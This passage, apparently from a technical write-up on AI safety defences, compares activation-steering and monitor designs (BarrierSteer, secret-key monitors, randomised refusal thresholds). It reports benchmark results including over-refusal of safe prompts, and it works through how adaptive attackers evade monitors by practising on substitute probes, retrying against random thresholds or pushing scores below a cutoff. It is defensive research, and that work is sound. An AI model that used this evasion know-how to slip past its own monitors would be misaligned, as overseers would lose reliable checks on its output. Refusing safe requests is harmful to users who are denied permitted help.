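BarrierSteer keeps an explicit threshold but makes the correction proportional to the problem. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, trained small neural networks to score activations, with positive scores for safe ones and negative scores for unsafe ones. The system checks the activation at every generated token. If the score b is below zero, it makes the smallest change u that satisfies:

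∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction that raises the safety score fastest, and α sets the steering strength. If b is −2 and α is 0.1, the correction must raise the score at a rate of at least 0.2 per token. A score of −0.1 requires a rate of only 0.01. A reply that barely crosses the threshold therefore gets a very small correction, whereas CAST would apply the full refusal vector.

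The table compares each model without and with BarrierSteer. The static figure is an average over nine published attack methods. The researchers used all nine in training but tested them on new harmful requests. They did not train on the adaptive attack.

| Model | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
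| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

Gemma had the worst protection of the four models under adaptive attack, although it had the best in static tests. Its result under adaptive attack also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Over-refusal rose by four points or less on every model.

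These results also depend on the steering strength, α. Tran and colleagues report using 0.01, but the figures for three of the models match their separate results for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than without steering. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut adaptive attack success from 25% to 13% but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 29% to 60%. The threshold stayed at zero throughout, so changing α traded successful attacks against false refusals, as changing θ does in a gate.

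Besides refusing some benign requests, the method lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 25% to 13% on Qwen2, though several of the other steering methods in the comparison caused a similar drop. Generation also took about 12% longer.

The gradual correction seems to help, since attacks succeeded considerably more often when the same safety score only triggered a fixed vector.

BarrierSteer can also combine separate scores for different kinds of harm and make a correction if any of them signals a problem. Without steering, 22.8% of Qwen2's replies to a set of harmful requests were harmful. This fell to an average of 4.7% when BarrierSteer used only one of 14 category scores, and to 0.9% when it used all 14. But this test used α = 1, and at that strength the same model refused 77% of safe XSTest prompts in the earlier tests. The low rate of harmful replies may therefore have come with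 many refusals of safe requests.

### Monitors with a secret key

Keeping a probe's weights secret gives limited protection because attackers can practise on a substitute probe. Aremu and colleagues propose activation watermarking, which makes the monitor depend on a secret key.

A provider can build a keyed monitor by choosing a secret random direction as the key, training the model to move its activations along that direction when it produces harmful content, and checking for this movement. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, a randomly guessed direction would be nearly perpendicular to the real one. An attacker who knows the method but not the key would therefore learn almost nothing about a prompt's score by testing it on a substitute monitor with a different key.

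The monitor still needs a threshold, and benign replies that move along the secret direction can cause false alarms. The key only makes it harder for an attacker to learn which prompts score below the threshold. That protection weakens if the provider publishes the model, because an attacker could search its activations for the pattern that training added.

Users could also learn something about the key from each refusal they see, so a keyed monitor is better suited to flagging conversations for later review than to refusing prompts immediately. The provider should be able to replace the key after a leak, which could require retraining the model.

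### A random threshold

A developer can make the threshold itself unpredictable by drawing a new θ for each prompt. If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between L and U, a prompt with a score of s in that range gets through with probability:

(U − s) / (U − L)

In the two-bell-curve example, a fixed θ of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. Drawing θ uniformly at random between 1.66 and 3.66 gives the same average rate. A prompt that scores just below 2.33 always gets past the fixed gate, but it gets past the random gate only 67% of the time.

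A random threshold helps very little against someone who can keep trying. With a new draw for each attempt, the chance of at least one success rises to 89% after two attempts and 99.6% after five. The random threshold is more useful against someone who needs many harmful answers and loses the account at the first alarm. The chance of getting five harmful prompts through in a row is 13%, compared with 100% for the fixed gate.

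A prompt that scores below 1.66 gets through whichever threshold is drawn. The attacker therefore has to lower the score by only another 0.67 to be certain of success. Extending the range downwards would make this harder, but the lowest thresholds cause most of the false alarms. A fixed θ of 1.66 would flag almost 5% of benign prompts.

A random threshold also performs worse when nobody is attacking. The hit rate on ordinary harmful prompts falls from 50% to 39% at the same false-alarm rate. A benign query that scores 2.0 would always pass the fixed gate, but the random one refuses it 17% of the time. The user or an attacker may get an answer by asking again. The developer can prevent identical prompts from getting a new draw by deriving θ from the prompt and a secret key, but a reworded prompt would still get a new draw.

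Lisý and colleagues found that randomising over several operating points forced rational attackers to use less effective attacks and substantially lowered the defender's expected loss. A refusal gate benefits in the same way only if, as in their model, alarms have consequences for the attacker or lowering the score makes the attack less useful.
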